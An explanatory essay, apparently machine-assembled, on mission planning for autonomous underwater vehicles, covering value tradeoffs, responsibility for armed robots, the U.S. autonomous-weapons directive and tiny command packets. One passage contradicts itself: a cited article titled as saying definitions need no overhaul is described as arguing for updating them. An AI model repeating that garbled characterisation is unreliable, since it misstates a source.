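Near the end of the survey, a battery fault leaves the vehicle with enough energy to stay at the surface and radio a compressed map ashore or to set out for home with the data on board, but not both. If it stays, the data are safe, and a ship has a 20% chance of finding the vehicle. If it leaves, it has a 60% chance of getting home, and otherwise the navy loses both the vehicle and the data.

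Let *D* be the value of the data and *V* the value of the vehicle. Staying is better when

D + 0.2V > 0.6D + 0.6V

which reduces to D > V. The decision depends entirely on which is worth more, and the orders don't include the answer. The staff did rank their limits, with the vehicle's survival above the quality of the map, but they were thinking of position errors and turn-back thresholds. Nobody asked the commander whether to give up the entire map for a better chance of saving the vehicle.

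A planner that works with values, like the one in the BAUUV program, is most useful here because it can resolve conflicts that no one considered, as long as everything at stake has a number. In the earlier example, the corridor was worth 60 points and the rest of the area 30, but the vehicle had no value, so the planner would always sacrifice it. A branch would also work, but the staff would need the commander's answer before writing it. A broader goal wouldn't help, because "bring the vehicle and its data home" is already broad and contains the conflict.

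The staff could find many of these conflicts by asking the commander to compare the goals two at a time. Six goals make 15 pairs, which would take an afternoon. The commander should also say how much of one goal to give up for another, because knowing that the data generally matters more than the vehicle doesn't settle whether to risk the vehicle for one more survey line.

### Who is responsible

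If the unarmed survey vehicle gets one of these cases wrong, it may tear a net or ignore a boat that needed help, whereas an armed vehicle could kill people nobody meant to attack.

Brutzman and his colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School hold that a robot is an object and can't bear moral responsibility, so the people who program, build, operate and command it must. In their view, whoever decides to deploy a system capable of lethal action is liable for what it does afterward, even if nobody foresaw it. They point out that naval leaders often answer for units with which they have little or no contact. They also draw on vicarious liability, the legal principle under which an employer, for example, can be liable for an employee's acts.

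The rule fits poorly with another part of their argument. They say liability assumes that a person could reasonably have foreseen the outcome, which is why one of their three requirements for orders is that the operator fully understand the mission. If an operator rehearsed every path and the vehicle then met something that none of them covered, the operator would be liable under the strict rule but perhaps not under the reasoning behind it.

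One way to reconcile the two is to treat the launch as the act that matters. An operator can't foresee a particular landslide but can foresee that something the instructions don't list will happen in a month at sea, and launches anyway. The other three failures fit this account more easily, because the staff can know before launch that the vehicle can't recognize distress, that purposes sometimes change, and that nobody has decided whether the data or the vehicle matters more.

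Brutzman and his colleagues summarize a debate over whether it is ethical for militaries to use lethal robots. Rob Sparrow of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control starts from the rules on conduct in war and concludes that such use is inherently unethical, because robots can't be held accountable for their actions. Ronald Arkin accepts Sparrow's premises but argues that if a system can make a lethal decision more reliably than a person, it is unethical not to use it.

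Sparrow holds that force is permissible only if someone is answerable for it, so a lower error rate can't make up for it if no one is. Arkin gives priority to the people whom fewer errors would spare. The strict rule would make the commander answerable, but Sparrow's defenders could reply that blaming a commander for an unforeseeable act only picks someone to punish, without showing that the commander did wrong.

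Arkin's argument depends on evidence that is hard to get for a vehicle out of contact for weeks. Take some invented error rates:

| Situation | Machine's error rate | Human's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Listed and tested in advance | 2% | 5% |
| Not listed | 40% | 10% |

The machine makes fewer errors overall than a human decision-maker only if unlisted situations are less than about 9% of the total. Tests before launch can measure error rates in listed situations, but they can't show how often unlisted ones will arise. For a submerged vehicle, the alternative may be no attack at all, and then comparing the machine with a human doesn't settle whether to send it.

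### Ending an engagement without calling home

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets American policy on this question. It doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't apply to an American cable survey. It also excludes mines but doesn't specify whether a vehicle that lays them counts as a weapon system.

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets on its own. A semi-autonomous system attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has picked. Such a group can be a particular flotilla but not a type of ship. An order loaded before launch to attack any submarine of a certain type would therefore make a vehicle autonomous, even though people chose the type. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for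 updating the definitions because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to War on the Rocks, a defense publication, officials and world leaders often say wrongly that US policy requires a human to approve each attack. Under the directive, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews in urgent cases.

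The passage that matters most for a submerged vehicle requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The 2012 version used "seek" instead of "obtain". The change is important under water because a vehicle may ask for input and get no reply, and under the newer wording it must then end the engagement.

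Paul Scharre, in notes published by the think tank CNAS (2023), pointed out that the directive's limit on area was new, since the earlier version had limited only time. He also noted a softer standard of proof, with testing and training now required to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons behave this way rather than to "ensure" it. The directive lists degraded communications and unanticipated situations among the causes of failure, so designers have to plan for both, but it does not require them to minimize the risk by having the weapon never engage.

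Suppose the commander allows attacks only inside a square 10 km on a side, and the vehicle's position error may have reached 2.8 km. To be sure it is inside the square, the vehicle must keep its estimated position at least 2.8 km from every edge. That leaves a square 4.4 km on a side, or 19% of the original area.

The time limit is a way to deal with a changed purpose. A survey vehicle that hears nothing should carry on, since the worst outcome is usually a wasted map. An armed vehicle that hears nothing may have missed a ceasefire, so its authority to attack should lapse unless someone renews it. With a check-in every three days, the staff must decide how many missed messages to tolerate. If 89% of messages get through, as in GALE's early glider trials, and failures are independent, the trade looks like this over five check-ins:

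| Authority lapses after | Chance of lapsing by accident | Longest time acting on canceled orders |
|---|---|---|
| One missed message | 44% | About 3 days |
| Two missed in a row | 4% | About 6 days |

A commander who can't accept three days of error shouldn't send an armed vehicle that checks in every three days.

The Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons may already have changed. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April to envision systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. The doctrine also says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own. Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of the report, *El Pentágono ve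 un papel más amplio para la IA*, adds that a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days from early June to update the policy. That period ended in early September, so staff should check for a newer text before relying on the 2023 wording. In any case, human monitoring would need a communications link, which a submerged vehicle usually lacks.

### What a short message can repair

People ashore can repair some of these failures if a little information gets through. Benjamin and colleagues expected a mix of central control and vehicle autonomy, tilted heavily toward autonomy, to work better than either alone. The slow link allows hourly or daily adjustments, in which operators might reposition vehicles after reading an ocean forecast or a report of noisy shipping, or use their experience to send one into the path of a moving object.

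The cable survey is slower still, since its vehicle surfaces only every three days. But if the vehicle waits at the surface for an answer, a delay of 10 to 30 minutes is short enough that a person can look at the photograph of the fishing boat or choose between the data and the vehicle.

A message to a vehicle that stays submerged has to be tiny. *NemeSys* (Abdullah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-kg vehicle from the University of Florida that accepts a new task as a 100-bit packet. Four bits identify a pattern, such as a circle, a spiral or back-and-forth survey lines. Up to six 8-bit numbers set details such as speed, depth and line spacing. The rest of the packet includes bits that let the receiver correct up to two errors and bits that mark where the message starts and ends.

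The packet would travel over a magnetoelectric link, which uses a compact low-frequency antenna. Abdullah and colleagues cite a range of 730 meters for it, so a transmitter would have to be close to the survey vehicle, which at 1.5 m/s would cross the circle of coverage in about 16 minutes. The packet format doesn't depend on that link. At the 100 bytes a minute that Benjamin and colleagues give for acoustic modems, the same packet would take 7.5 seconds to send.

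Tests of NemeSys have covered the software much better than the communication. In simulation, the vehicle lengthened its survey lines over a shipwreck, switched from a helix to a square around an oil-well device, and changed its patrol around an underwater data center. In a small tank, it moved between depths of 0.5 and 1 meter on command. Both tests fed commands directly to the software instead of sending them through water, and in trials in freshwater springs the vehicle ran a script stored on board, so none of these tests shows how often a real message would arrive intact. The reported delay of under 50 milliseconds is an average per waypoint. Replanning a circle with 36 waypoints took up to 1.62 seconds, which would still be quick enough for any survey.

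A code that names only patterns would do little to change the purpose of the cable survey, but the staff could give its 16 values other meanings, such as "corridor dropped, map the rest" or "save the data before the vehicle". Two of the 8-bit numbers could mark any point in the survey area to within about 120 meters along the lines and 50 meters across them, which is more precise than the vehicle's own navigation.

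| Failure | What the vehicle must send | What people could send back | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landslide | Depths that disagree | Lines to map again | The vehicle has to notice the difference |
| Drifting boat | A photograph and a position | Leave, or stay and keep reporting | The photograph needs far more than 100 bits |
| Corridor dropped | Nothing | Map the rest | The old purpose applies until the message arrives |
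| Data or vehicle | Energy left and the damage | Transmit, or come home | The vehicle needs a default if no reply comes |

The code is a set of branches that people ashore trigger, so it can carry only meanings that the staff settled before launch. If the company moved its route outside the survey area, the list might have no value that fit, and the staff would have to send a new script when the vehicle next surfaced. A vehicle on a covert mission might be able to listen without transmitting, so it could receive word that the corridor no longer mattered, but nobody ashore would find out about the landslide or the boat.
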